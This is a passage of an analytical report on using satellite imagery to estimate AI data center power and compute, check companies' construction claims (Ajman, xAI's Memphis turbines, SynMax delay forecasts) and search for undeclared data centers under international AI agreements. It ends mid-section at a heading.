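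Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, objected in 2024 that satellite images don't reveal which chips a data center contains. The type of chip can make a large difference. In Epoch AI's entry for Omaha, all five existing and planned buildings have the same IT power, but the estimated computing capacity rises tenfold from the first to the last.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
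|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The whole increase comes from assumptions about the chips. Two Chinese sites show the same effect. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates 169 MW of IT power but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because the team assumes Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20. Huawei's data center at Horinger has almost the same power, but the database lists it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, on the assumption that it mostly uses Huawei's own Ascend 910C.

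Analysts can narrow down which chips a data center uses without seeing them. The team keeps separate estimates of which companies own which chips, and it assumes that chips go into service about one quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center operational by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200 chips, and that a Google site that opened in early 2026 uses a mix of two generations of Google's own TPU chips. A building's power also limits how many chips of any given type it can run.

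This reply is convincing for a known site with a known owner, but weaker when the owner is uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents for another campus in Inner Mongolia, but describes the chips as only "possibly" owned by ByteDance. The ownership data would also be wrong for a company that acquired chips secretly. And an operator can replace the chips in a finished building without changing anything outside, if the new ones give off a similar amount of heat.

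The reasoning could also become circular. Epoch AI derives its figures for xAI's chips, and partly those for Amazon's, from its analysis of the companies' data centers. Using those figures to estimate the chips in the same data centers would only reproduce the original assumption, so the team uses only the parts of its ownership data that don't come from that analysis.

Errors in the estimates of IT power and of computing per watt also multiply. If the first is 1.4 times too high and the second is 1.5 times too high, the computing estimate is 2.1 times too high. The factor of 1.4 therefore applies to a site's IT power, not to its H100-equivalents.

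Even an accurate power estimate gives only an upper limit on what a site could do. It doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions, or who is using them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from Amazon, Oracle and others, often under secret terms.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

The method matters more where analysts have no permits to compare with the images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) condenses Epoch's November 2026 report on one such site, in Inner Mongolia. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, the entry for Horinger relies on images, the cooling model, company statements and data about chips, while the entry for Omaha cites regulatory filings among its evidence.

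Land clearing began in October 2023 in three zones where satellite images show demolished villages. Only the West and South zones later received enough cooling equipment to suggest AI computing, so the estimate leaves out the North zone. Cooling thus helped distinguish AI buildings from ordinary data center buildings on the same campus. Huawei's documents indicate that the site uses servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports this interpretation.

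Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of each building from what was visible outside it.

| Building | First judged operational | Evidence besides a finished structure | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 11, 2025 | Color artifacts on some tower fans | 42 MW |
| 4 (South) | May 12, 2026 | Color artifacts on some tower fans; cars parked in front | 45 MW |
| 5 (South) | August 18, 2026 | Color artifacts on some tower fans | 83 MW |
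| Total | | | 170 MW |

The color artifacts appear because many satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart. A fan blade that turns between recordings is in a slightly different position in each color, which leaves colored fringes in the combined image. The fringes show that a fan was moving when the satellite passed, but the computers may not have been working, since an operator may run the fans to test them. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes color artifacts on a few fans at a site in Alabama but still counts the site's power as 0 MW, because construction equipment and unfinished ground suggested that work was continuing.

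On March 5, 2026, water vapor was visible above some of Building 1's cooling towers but not above those of Building 4, where a crane was still standing. The analysts concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. The absence of vapor there was stronger evidence because other towers on the campus were producing vapor that day. A coal plant near the Lanzhou diffusion plant provided the same kind of comparison in 2000.

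#### How reliable the Horinger figures are

If the general factor of 1.4 applies, the real IT power is probably between about 120 and 240 MW. The share of racks that contain computers is also uncertain. The team used a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the whole Horinger New Area, but Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier.

Occupancy probably also explains why the published figures differ. Cottier and Bye put the campus's IT power for AI at up to 286 MW across four buildings, one of which is not yet running. The database lists 216 MW for the same four buildings once the last one opens, which is about 76% of 286 MW. The larger figure would then be the power the buildings could supply, and the smaller one what the installed computers use.

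Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* also reports estimates of 304 MW based on the substation and 230 MW based on the backup generators. Both are within about 20% of 286 MW, but they are only a rough check because substations and generators also supply the cooling system. Information on the occupancy rate, the Ascend chips and some of the dates comes from company or government statements, so Xataka goes too far in describing the estimate as the result of what satellites show rather than official data.

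The computing estimate assumes about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 76% of the speed of an H100, so they account for roughly 80,000 of the 81,000 H100-equivalents. The total is about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as the Ascend chips. If Horinger secretly held those Nvidia chips instead, its capacity would still be less than a fifth of that of Colossus 2. The conclusion that Horinger is much smaller is therefore more certain than the estimate of 81,000.

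The cost estimate is less certain. The database puts the cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, the rate it uses for every site. About $12 billion of that rate is for construction and land, but construction may be far cheaper in China. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis put the cost of the Galaxy campus at one fifth that of comparable American projects.

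Forecasts for the site depend on more assumptions. A fifth AI building, Building 6, was under construction in August 2026, while work on Building 3 had not begun. The database lists February 2028 as Building 6's expected opening date, which is the average of two estimates, one based on how long earlier buildings at Horinger took and the other on a similar Huawei building in Wuhu. With all five buildings running, the campus would have 351 MW of IT power and 141,000 H100-equivalents. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings.

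### How much of the world's AI computing the database covers

When the database opened in November 2025, its 13 sites held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI reported that by September 16, 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of delivered capacity. The estimate for December 3, 2026, was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

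The interval is wide partly because the share is a ratio of two uncertain estimates: the capacity of the listed sites and a world total that the team calculates from chip sales. A wrong assumption about the chips at a few very large sites could change the share noticeably.

Newer sites have also added less coverage on average. The first 13 sites averaged more than one percentage point each, while the next 73 added about 29 points in total, or 0.4 each. The comparison is rough because the world total grew and the earlier sites expanded in the meantime. The decline fits the team's policy of starting with the largest data centers and accepting smaller ones outside the United States to make the coverage more global.

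The missing half of computing capacity is not necessarily hidden, because the database leaves out, with some exceptions, data centers that began operating before 2024 and includes planned ones only after construction has started. Many sites below 100 MW are also missing, and Epoch AI warns that together they could hold significant computing capacity. Some data centers may be so obscure that no news report, rumor or existing database mentions them. The coverage estimate can't show how much of the missing capacity is at such sites, because it relies on chip sales data, which show how many chips exist but not where they are.

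## Checking companies' construction claims against images

Companies often announce a data center's opening date long before the building exists, then report progress during construction. Outsiders can compare these statements with dated satellite images, because foundations and roofs are visible from above.

### The steel frame at Ajman

In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, a large builder of data centers in the Middle East, announced a 100 MW facility in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared Khazna's announcements with free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth. The analyst who made the comparison had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

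| Khazna's statement | What the images show |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2024: construction has begun | October 14, 2024: the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground, the start of a road |
| October 2024: operational by the third quarter of 2025 | August 22, 2025: a metal frame nearing completion, with bare foundation at the eastern end |
| April 21, 2025: "steel structures" complete | April 3, 2025: unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground |
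| April 2025: first phase complete in December 2026 | November 13, 2025: significant progress on the roof |

The first statement was accurate. Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels were enough to confirm it because the planned 100,000 m² footprint covers about 1,000 of them. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, already showed two fenced construction yards.

The claim about the steel is harder to judge, because the nearest image was taken 18 days before the press release and builders can put up a lot of steel in that time. The later images, from May 28 and June 10, are stronger evidence because they still show pale slabs, probably concrete, on a dark base layer. The visible metal frame neared completion only around August and may not have been finished even then.

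The Federation cautions that Khazna may have meant something other than this frame by "steel structures", such as one part of the building. It still concludes that the press release was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further along than it was. The images support a narrower conclusion, that the frame of the whole building was unfinished in April. They can't show why Khazna made the claim.

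The original opening date was unrealistic. Khazna had promised to complete the site within 15 months, while the Federation puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. Anyone could have noticed the delay by comparing Khazna's two announcements, but the images provided independent evidence of how much work remained.

#### Eight stages of construction

From this case, the Federation derived eight stages for tracking other data centers:

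1. Site clearing
2. Planning of the data hall
3. Foundations
4. Steel framing
5. Roofing
6. Cladding
7. Cooling equipment, ventilation and substations
8. Commissioning, the testing before a facility opens

The order of construction stages helps analysts check claims, because a frame can't be complete where the foundation beneath it is missing. But a long building can be at several stages at once, as Ajman was. Some stages are also easier to see than others. An image taken from straight above shows the roof but hardly any of the wall cladding, and most commissioning happens indoors.

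The Federation also suggests that analysts could use a hall's foundations to estimate how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold, but it doesn't test this at Ajman. Once the roof is on, analysts would need older images to make this estimate.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

Local groups in Memphis, Tennessee, arranged a flight to find out how many gas turbines Elon Musk's company xAI had installed to power its Colossus data center. Photographs taken from the aircraft on March 31, 2025, showed 35. Together, the turbines could generate 422 MW, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. The Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, pointed out that xAI had applied for permits for fewer than 35.

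A sharp satellite image could have provided the same count of turbines. In one such image, the Federation recognized the turbines by their cylindrical exhaust stacks, square air filters and neat rows. The backup generators nearby were smaller. Later counts show how the number of turbines changed.

| Date | Turbines | Type of image | Permit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 35 | Photographs from an aircraft | None; application pending |
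| July 1, 2025 | 24 | Thermal images | None; the county announced one for 15 the next day |
| October 19, 2025 | 12 | Satellite image | 15 turbines |

Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports the Center's July count, which suggests that xAI had removed some turbines before it received the permit. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* instead says that xAI removed the unpermitted turbines only after it received the permit.

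#### What the law required

The Federation of American Scientists describes the 35 turbines as a clear violation of permits for 15 temporary turbines that xAI was offered in 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) instead states that xAI had installed all 35 without any permit. Local officials didn't claim that a permit existed either. They argued that an exemption let xAI run the turbines for up to 364 days without one, according to Fortune (2025). A lawyer for the Center replied that no such exemption applied to turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. xAI maintained that it was complying with the law.

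The photographs therefore showed how many turbines there were, but not whether xAI needed a permit for them. A series of dated images could help check the 364-day limit by showing when turbines first appeared. But an operator could replace a turbine with another of the same model between images, and the two would look alike.

The October count was below the permitted number, which the Federation took as proof that xAI had changed its behavior. A single image shows that the company had removed most of the turbines. But the permit also requires xAI to record every startup and shutdown and the fuel it burns, and those records can't be checked from an image. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss an appeal against the permit, the Memphis Flyer reported. The board considered the appeal moot, according to Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board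 denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025).

#### The second plant, in Mississippi

The dispute then moved to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a gas plant for its larger Colossus 2 data center. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, alleging that the company had installed at least 27 turbines there without the necessary permits. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used thermal drone footage to examine the site. Unlike ordinary photographs, thermal images can show which of the turbines present are hot.

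The main legal argument was over whether the turbines were "mobile", which again can't be resolved by counting them. Mississippi's regulator had accepted that they were because they stayed on flatbed trailers. In March 2026 it issued a permit for a plant with 41 turbines, according to the NAACP (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that on October 30 a federal judge ruled that the trailer-mounted turbines did not count as mobile sources and let the lawsuit proceed. The court had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction. The site had grown further by then, with 59 turbines in July according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could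 take at least a year.

### Estimating grid power from a substation's size

The Federation of American Scientists also used the October 2025 image of Memphis to estimate how much power Colossus could draw from the grid. The image shows three substations. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published a satellite image marked with the capacities of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW substation, so the Federation inferred that it could supply about 150 MW.

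This agrees with the figures the utility announced in May 2025. xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the small substation and 142 MW from the first large one, and the utility was building another substation to supply a further 150 MW that fall. The Federation treats the difference between 142 and 150 MW as a sign that such estimates are inexact, but it may not be an error, because a substation can supply less than its full capacity.

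The agreement is still weak evidence for the method. The utility had announced the third substation's purpose five months before the satellite took the image, so this was not a blind test. The two large substations served the same customer at the same site and probably had similar designs. At another site, an analyst might have no labeled substation to compare with. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be inside a building.

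Substations also don't show the power that a site generates itself. In spring 2025, an estimate based only on the grid connection would have put Colossus at 150 MW, while the turbines outside could generate up to 422 MW more. Epoch AI's cooling model works regardless of where the electricity comes from, but its range for the site, about 200 to 500 MW, is too wide to test a claim of 300 MW closely.

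### SynMax's estimate that 40% of projects were at risk of delay

On April 16, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that almost 40% of the US data centers due in 2026 were at risk of opening more than three months late, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The figure came from SynMax, which also assessed images of bomb damage in Iran. SynMax sells its construction data to investors and energy companies, and its *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* used the newspaper's article as advertising.

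The best-known example was a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. By early April, builders had cleared land for six of the ten planned buildings, but construction was visible on only one. Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that SynMax expected the first building no earlier than December. The pace of comparable projects suggested late 2027. At another OpenAI site, in Milam County, only one building was under construction, while the Abilene site was on track.

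#### How SynMax infers a delay

SynMax says in *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* (2026) that it checks more than 2,600 data center projects every week. For each one, it records when the land was cleared and when the first structure appeared. It then uses the construction times of earlier projects to estimate the earliest, median and latest opening dates. It compares these estimates with the date announced by the owner or listed by IIR Energy, a SynMax partner that tracks industrial projects.

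SynMax describes this as a probability model but gives few details. The examples it published in April 2026 show how some of the forecasts work.

| Unit | Land cleared | First structure | Announced opening | SynMax's median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | September 3, 2025 | March 3, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | April 20, 2027 |
| CMH-02-1 | July 12, 2025 | November 13, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |
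| CMH-02-2 | February 21, 2026 | March 24, 2026 | December 31, 2027 | May 11, 2027 |
| CLT04 | March 13, 2026 | None by April 23 | June 30, 2026 | December 12, 2027 |

For all three units that had a structure, the estimates fit the same formula to the day:

median opening date = date of first structure + 413 days.

For CLT04, the median date is 639 days after land clearing. The three forecasts therefore don't appear to depend on how quickly each project was advancing. SynMax described work on CMH-02-2 as accelerated, but allowed it the same 413 days as the others. The forecast put it ahead of schedule because its announced date was unusually late.

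A company's optimistic press release can't influence a fixed interval. Averaged over hundreds of projects, the interval may also give a reasonable idea of how many will be late, but for a single building it could be wrong by many months. Its accuracy also depends on dating the first structure correctly, and Epoch AI warns that the infrequency of sharp images limits how precisely analysts can date early construction.

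SynMax has since introduced a weekly progress score of 0, 1 or 2 for each project, which could make its forecasts more sensitive to the actual pace of work. Scores from before the first structure count half as much as later ones. The company was still announcing this score when the *Financial Times* published the 40% figure.

It is unclear how much of SynMax's image analysis is automatic. The *Financial Times* described SynMax as a satellite and AI analytics group, and customers can ask its AI agents about the data. But SynMax's technical documentation includes a field for comments made "after reviewing satellite images", without specifying whether a person or software reviews them. SynMax also gives no recall or precision figures for detecting cleared land or new structures in its descriptions of the method.

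Accounts also differ on what other evidence was used. SynMax describes its analysis as purely observational, with no interviews or permit reviews. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports that the satellite findings were checked against company statements, permits and interviews. The newspaper may have done that checking itself. Images can't show why a project is late, but construction executives told the newspaper about shortages of electricians and pipe fitters, which could explain the delays.

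#### What the companies replied

OpenAI said its construction program was on schedule. Oracle said the same about each data center it was developing for OpenAI, and the developer SB Energy said the same about the Milam County site. In these replies, the companies didn't dispute what the images show. The quoted parts also don't include opening dates for individual buildings, which outsiders could have used to check the companies' claims later.

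Both sides could be right if they are using different schedules. Tom's Hardware reported that the Shackelford campus was due in the second half of 2026. An opening in December would be on time if that date referred to the first building, but if it referred to all ten, the campus was far behind, because construction was visible on only one of them in April.

Companies can also hide a delay by changing the announced date. SynMax therefore began recording both the original and current dates. Reports on the 40% figure don't specify which date was used, although the choice could change the result considerably.

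#### Whether later events confirmed the estimate

A check made before the article supports SynMax's general approach. An industry database listed two 50 MW units at a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, as operational. On March 9, 2026, SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that the first unit looked complete but its rooftop cooling equipment was uniformly cold, and that the second was still a steel frame with some wall panels. The database was wrong about the second unit and probably about the first. But SynMax chose this site because it already suspected a delay, so the result doesn't show how often its forecasts are right.

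The data company Sightline Climate independently estimated that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. A figure of 40% for the United States is therefore plausible, although the two companies may define a delay differently.

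SynMax's follow-up in June, *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), reported that several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, while projects totaling about 4.5 gigawatts had slipped to late 2027. SynMax also found that half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, but many of those due in late 2027 had not done so by June 2026.

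Nobody appears to have published an independent count of how many of the 2026 projects missed their dates by more than three months. A complete count isn't possible yet, because a data center due on December 31, 2026, can't be three months late until the end of March 2027.

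## Searching for data centers that nobody has announced

The locations of Khazna's and xAI's sites were known before anyone compared images with the companies' claims. Verifying an international agreement to limit AI computing would be harder, because someone would have to find data centers that their owners keep secret, possibly in a country that refuses inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes satellite images as one of ten methods for checking compliance.

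Wasil and colleagues assume that an agreement would cap computing capacity or restrict where large data centers could be located. A warning would have to come before a violator gained a meaningful advantage. Analysts would look for cooling units, deliveries of computing equipment and, in infrared images, heat. Software would sort the images, an idea taken from nuclear monitoring. The paper surveys methods but does not test them.

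Later proposals are more cautious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes images as most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and that it may be hard to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. A search would therefore produce a list of places to inspect, and if a country refused inspections, it could remain unclear whether a site was an AI data center.

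The difficulty of the search depends on the size above which data centers would be banned or monitored. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, six of which include satellite surveillance. One would prohibit computing facilities faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second, and another would set the limit at 10²⁰. If these limits refer to 8-bit arithmetic, they correspond to about 5,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents. Facilities of those sizes would draw roughly 5 MW and 50 MW if they used H100 chips. A third proposal would require monitoring of 16 or more H100 chips, and 16 fit into two servers.

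### Detectors for data centers and their parts

In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists judged that automated detection of data centers was still "primarily conceptual". It cited the many training images a detector would need and the difficulty of telling data centers apart from other industrial facilities. It doubted that even an analyst could find a hyperscale data center (at least 50 to 100 MW, by its definition) without already knowing its location, because the buildings might be too generic.

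That judgment is too strong if it covers recognizing a data center in a given image. Joshua Clymer had published a classifier that does this in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. But they don't give its false-positive rate, and the detection rate means little without it, because a program that flagged every building would also find every data center. They acknowledge that their estimate of the smallest detectable site relies on this one analysis.

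Free 10 m images contain some of the same information. In the 2026 benchmark by Guthrie and colleagues, data centers were among the easier facilities to recognize. But every image in that test showed some kind of infrastructure, while a search would cover mostly fields, forests and towns. The Federation's judgment still looks about right for a search of a whole country.

Companies already sell software for the easier task of watching known sites. Vantor (2026) advertises object detection that monitors data center construction sites chosen by the customer and shows whether major equipment has arrived and whether work appears to have stalled.

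There are many more training examples of data centers than of nuclear plants. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) maps more than 1,200 American data centers from a list that Business Insider published. Such lists need checking before anyone trains a network on them. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), people confirmed listed sites on satellite and aerial images, which was possible because companies reuse building designs and group the buildings on campuses. But an address sometimes pointed to a different building on the campus, and an image could be older than the data center.

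A network trained on these lists would learn mainly what American data centers look like, but a treaty search would take place elsewhere. The network could be much less accurate there, as the classifier that Mondal and colleagues trained on industrial sites was in a country missing from its training images.

#### Cooling towers

Software for finding cooling towers already exists, but it was built for other purposes. In 2024, health researchers described one detector in *The Lancet Digital Health* for tracing outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, which people catch by breathing in contaminated mist. The mapping company Esri released another in November 2023, trained on American towers. Esri's *Introduction to the model* lists its average precision as 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this score doesn't measure how many false alarms the model would raise per square kilometer.

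The larger problem is resolution. Esri specifies images with 4 to 15 cm pixels, while the sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels of about 30 cm. A tower covers a quarter as many pixels at 30 cm as at 15 cm. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a country hiding a data center can close its airspace to them. The model would therefore need retraining on satellite images before anyone could use it for a treaty.

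Retraining might work well for large cooling towers. The fans on Google's towers in Omaha are 5.5 m wide, or about 18 pixels at 30 cm per pixel. Air-cooled chillers have many smaller fans, and a fan one meter wide would be only about three pixels wide. The Federation of American Scientists says that these small fans are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm, so a detector might have to rely on the shape of the chillers and their arrangement in rows.

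A cooling tower is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² had one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Seeing a tower changes the odds that a building is a data center according to

new odds = old odds × (share of data centers with a tower / share of other buildings with a tower).

If every data center had a cooling tower, finding a tower would multiply the odds that a building is a data center by 33 for small buildings but only 2.3 for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard a group of towers beside a small building as a telling anomaly. A 100 MW site will usually have a large building, and checking only for a tower would rule out fewer than 60% of the other large buildings. So a detector would have to measure how much cooling equipment there is, as Epoch AI's analysts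 do by hand.

#### Substations

American substations are fairly distinctive from above, and Idaho National Laboratory's reactor classifier already had a category for them. But any factory that uses a lot of power needs a substation, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that one next to a data hall may serve a different facility. Searching for substations alone therefore can't produce a useful list of candidates, though a substation can support the case for a site that has other signs of being a data center.

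### Searching by similarity

Embeddings would let analysts search for places similar to a few known data centers instead of training a large network. If the first results are poor, Google's *Similarity Search with Satellite Embedding Dataset* recommends adjusting the reference places or the similarity threshold and searching again.

Earth Index, which has one embedding for each 320 m square, offers two versions of this search. Maron (2026), in *Launching Earth Index Deep Search for comprehensive planetary data*, explains that its Quick Search averages the embeddings of the places a user has marked as right and subtracts the average of those marked as wrong:

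search direction = average of right examples − average of wrong examples.

The tool then ranks other places by how well they match this direction. The ranking is almost instant, but Maron says it is not exhaustive. Deep Search takes minutes. It trains a small classifier on the marked examples, often fewer than 100, and applies it to every square in the area. It can return more than 100,000 results, about 100 times as many as Quick Search.

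That capacity is useful for finding cattle farms, which Climate TRACE has mapped with Earth Index, because there are tens of thousands of them. For data centers, a list that long would be mostly false alarms. A country of 9.6 million km², about the size of China or the United States, contains roughly 94 million of these squares, so a list of 100,000 would include about 0.1% of them. If the country had 200 large data centers, the list's precision could be no higher than about 0.2%, counting one square per site. Maron gives no recall or precision for any type of facility.

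Each square covers about 102,000 m², which suits the task because it almost exactly matches the planned footprint of the 100 MW facility at Ajman. A smaller data center would share its square with parking lots and neighboring buildings, and the square's embedding would combine them all.

There is little evidence on how well embeddings transfer between regions. Edidem, Li and colleagues test this with AlphaEarth in *Transferability of Earth Foundation Model Embeddings for Spatially Implicit Infrastructure Mapping*. They train models on drainage crossings in Nebraska and apply them in Illinois, North Dakota and California, but their abstract doesn't give results. Drainage crossings are also harder to detect than data centers, because many are hidden under roads and a model has to infer them from the terrain.

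Embeddings can also reveal new construction. Earth Genome's *Embeddings for all* suggests comparing the embeddings of one place at different times. AlphaEarth's yearly summaries are too slow for early warning, but by November 2026 Earth Index was testing a monthly search for changes.

### A search in four steps

A plausible search would combine these tools, starting with the cheapest images:

1. Software flags new construction on free Sentinel-2 images.
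2. A filter keeps large sites near high-voltage lines.
3. Analysts or software examine images with 30 cm pixels for fans, generators and substations.
4. Analysts review the remaining candidates and recommend sites for inspection.

**Detecting construction** has been tested more thoroughly than the other steps, in the SMART program, but the best published F1 score for free images was below 50%. Even a perfect detector would produce a long list. A country of 9.6 million km² would have about 150,000 building projects if just a tenth of its area had them as close together as in SMART's larger collection, which has one per 6.4 km².

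A minimum size would shorten the list of candidate sites, and it is easy to apply because 50,000 m² of cleared ground covers 500 Sentinel-2 pixels. But large factories and warehouses would remain on the list.

A 100 MW data center normally needs a high-voltage connection, so distance to the nearest high-voltage power line is a reasonable filter. It would remove quarries and farms in remote places, but few factories, because they need the same lines. It could also discard a site that generates its own power, as Colossus partly did with its gas turbines. It would be safer to use the distance only to rank candidates, and to rank sites beside power plants highly too, since Wasil and colleagues mention placing a data center inside a power plant as a way to avoid detection.

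In satellite images with 30 cm resolution, an analyst can look for the combination of equipment that Epoch AI uses to recognize data centers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large building lined with trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse instead. General-purpose AI models might do some of this work if analysts asked them about one part at a time, as Mondal and colleagues did, but that test included no data centers.

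This step is more expensive because cooling fans appear late in construction, as they did at Omaha. A sharp image taken soon after the land is cleared would show bare soil. To catch the fans early, analysts would need new images of each unfinished candidate every few months.

Reviewers could still mistake cryptocurrency mines for AI data centers, because both are buildings full of computers that need a great deal of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW on average. An analyst could exclude some of them with business records, but a country hiding an AI data center could describe it as a cryptocurrency mine.

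### What the false alarms would cost

Suppose software divides the country's 9.6 million km² into tiles of 1 km², 200 of which contain a large data center. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first two steps find 180 data centers and raise about 9,600 false alarms. Precision is 1.8%, low for the same reason as in the search for missile batteries.

A rate of 0.1% is optimistic. In SMART's tests, false detections covered 2.5% of the area without construction, though mostly in busy urban regions. The table compares the two rates.

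| | False-positive rate of 0.1% | False-positive rate of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers found | 180 | 180 |
| False alarms | 9,600 | 240,000 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 0.07% |
| Sharp images at $15 per candidate | $147,000 | $3.6 million |
| Sharp images at $3,000 per candidate | $29 million | $720 million |
| Review at ten minutes per candidate | 1,630 hours | 40,000 hours |

The prices come from the Federation of American Scientists, which reports that commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The lower figure in the table assumes that a supplier sells a single square kilometer at the lowest price. The higher figure assumes a separate purchase for every candidate, since a recent, sharp image usually costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. The real cost would probably be in between, because one image can cover several candidates in an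 industrial area. Repeating the images every three months for two years would multiply the cost by eight.

At the lower false-positive rate, these costs are small for a government. The review would take one analyst less than a year. For comparison, a single 1,000 MW data center costs $38 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate. Buying sharp images of the whole country at $15 per square kilometer would cost $144 million, about 1,000 times as much as checking only the candidates. At a false-positive rate of 2.5%, the search would need more than 20 full-time analysts and might be too expensive for a research group, but a large state could still afford it.

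Software could shorten the review by screening the sharp images before people see them. If it kept 90% of the data centers and 2% of the other candidates, 162 data centers and 192 false alarms would remain, and people could review them in about 59 hours. Both rates are assumptions. This step would not reduce image costs, and it would lower overall recall from 90% to 81%.

Most of the 200 data centers would presumably be declared or already known, so finding them again would be worth little. Suppose that only five are secret. The search would find four or five of them, if they are as easy to recognize as the others, and analysts would work through more than 2,000 false alarms for each. The chance of finding all five would be

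0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

A treaty partner would care about that figure more than about precision. After the first search, analysts can limit rechecks to dismissed sites that have changed, so false alarms take less work to handle. If a secret site's design caused the software to miss it, later searches would probably miss it too.

### Sites that would escape

The calculation assumes that secret data centers are ordinary ones that nobody has reported. But someone who expects a search can choose the building, cooling system and size to avoid detection.

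#### Existing buildings and hidden equipment

Moving servers into an existing factory doesn't disturb the ground, so the first step would not flag it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller data centers often occupy ordinary commercial or industrial buildings. Analysts could skip the search for construction and look directly for cooling equipment, but then they would need sharp images of every large building in the country.

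The equipment can also be indoors, where satellites can't see it. Some hot countries have indoor substations, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too, although their cooling towers are outside. A detector trained to recognize fans would miss Amazon's standard data centers, even though the company isn't trying to hide them.

Thermal images could help find some of these buildings. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising because the heat of the computers is hard to mask. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a data center may also be recognizable because it stays at nearly the same temperature all day. The company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with 3.5 m resolution, on March 30, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects images at that resolution to show useful signs of data halls and their equipment.

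The amount of heat supports this expectation. At Ajman's planned density, a data center would release at least 1,000 watts per square meter of building. That is more than twice the highest figure for the centrifuge plant at Almelo, which Landsat's coarse thermal images didn't clearly show. It is about 40% of the figure for the diffusion plant at Portsmouth, which the images did show. But bakeries, steelworks and chemical plants are also warm, some of them around the clock, so a thermal image would show only that a building uses a lot of energy. That might be enough to put it on the list.

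#### Underground sites and cooling with water

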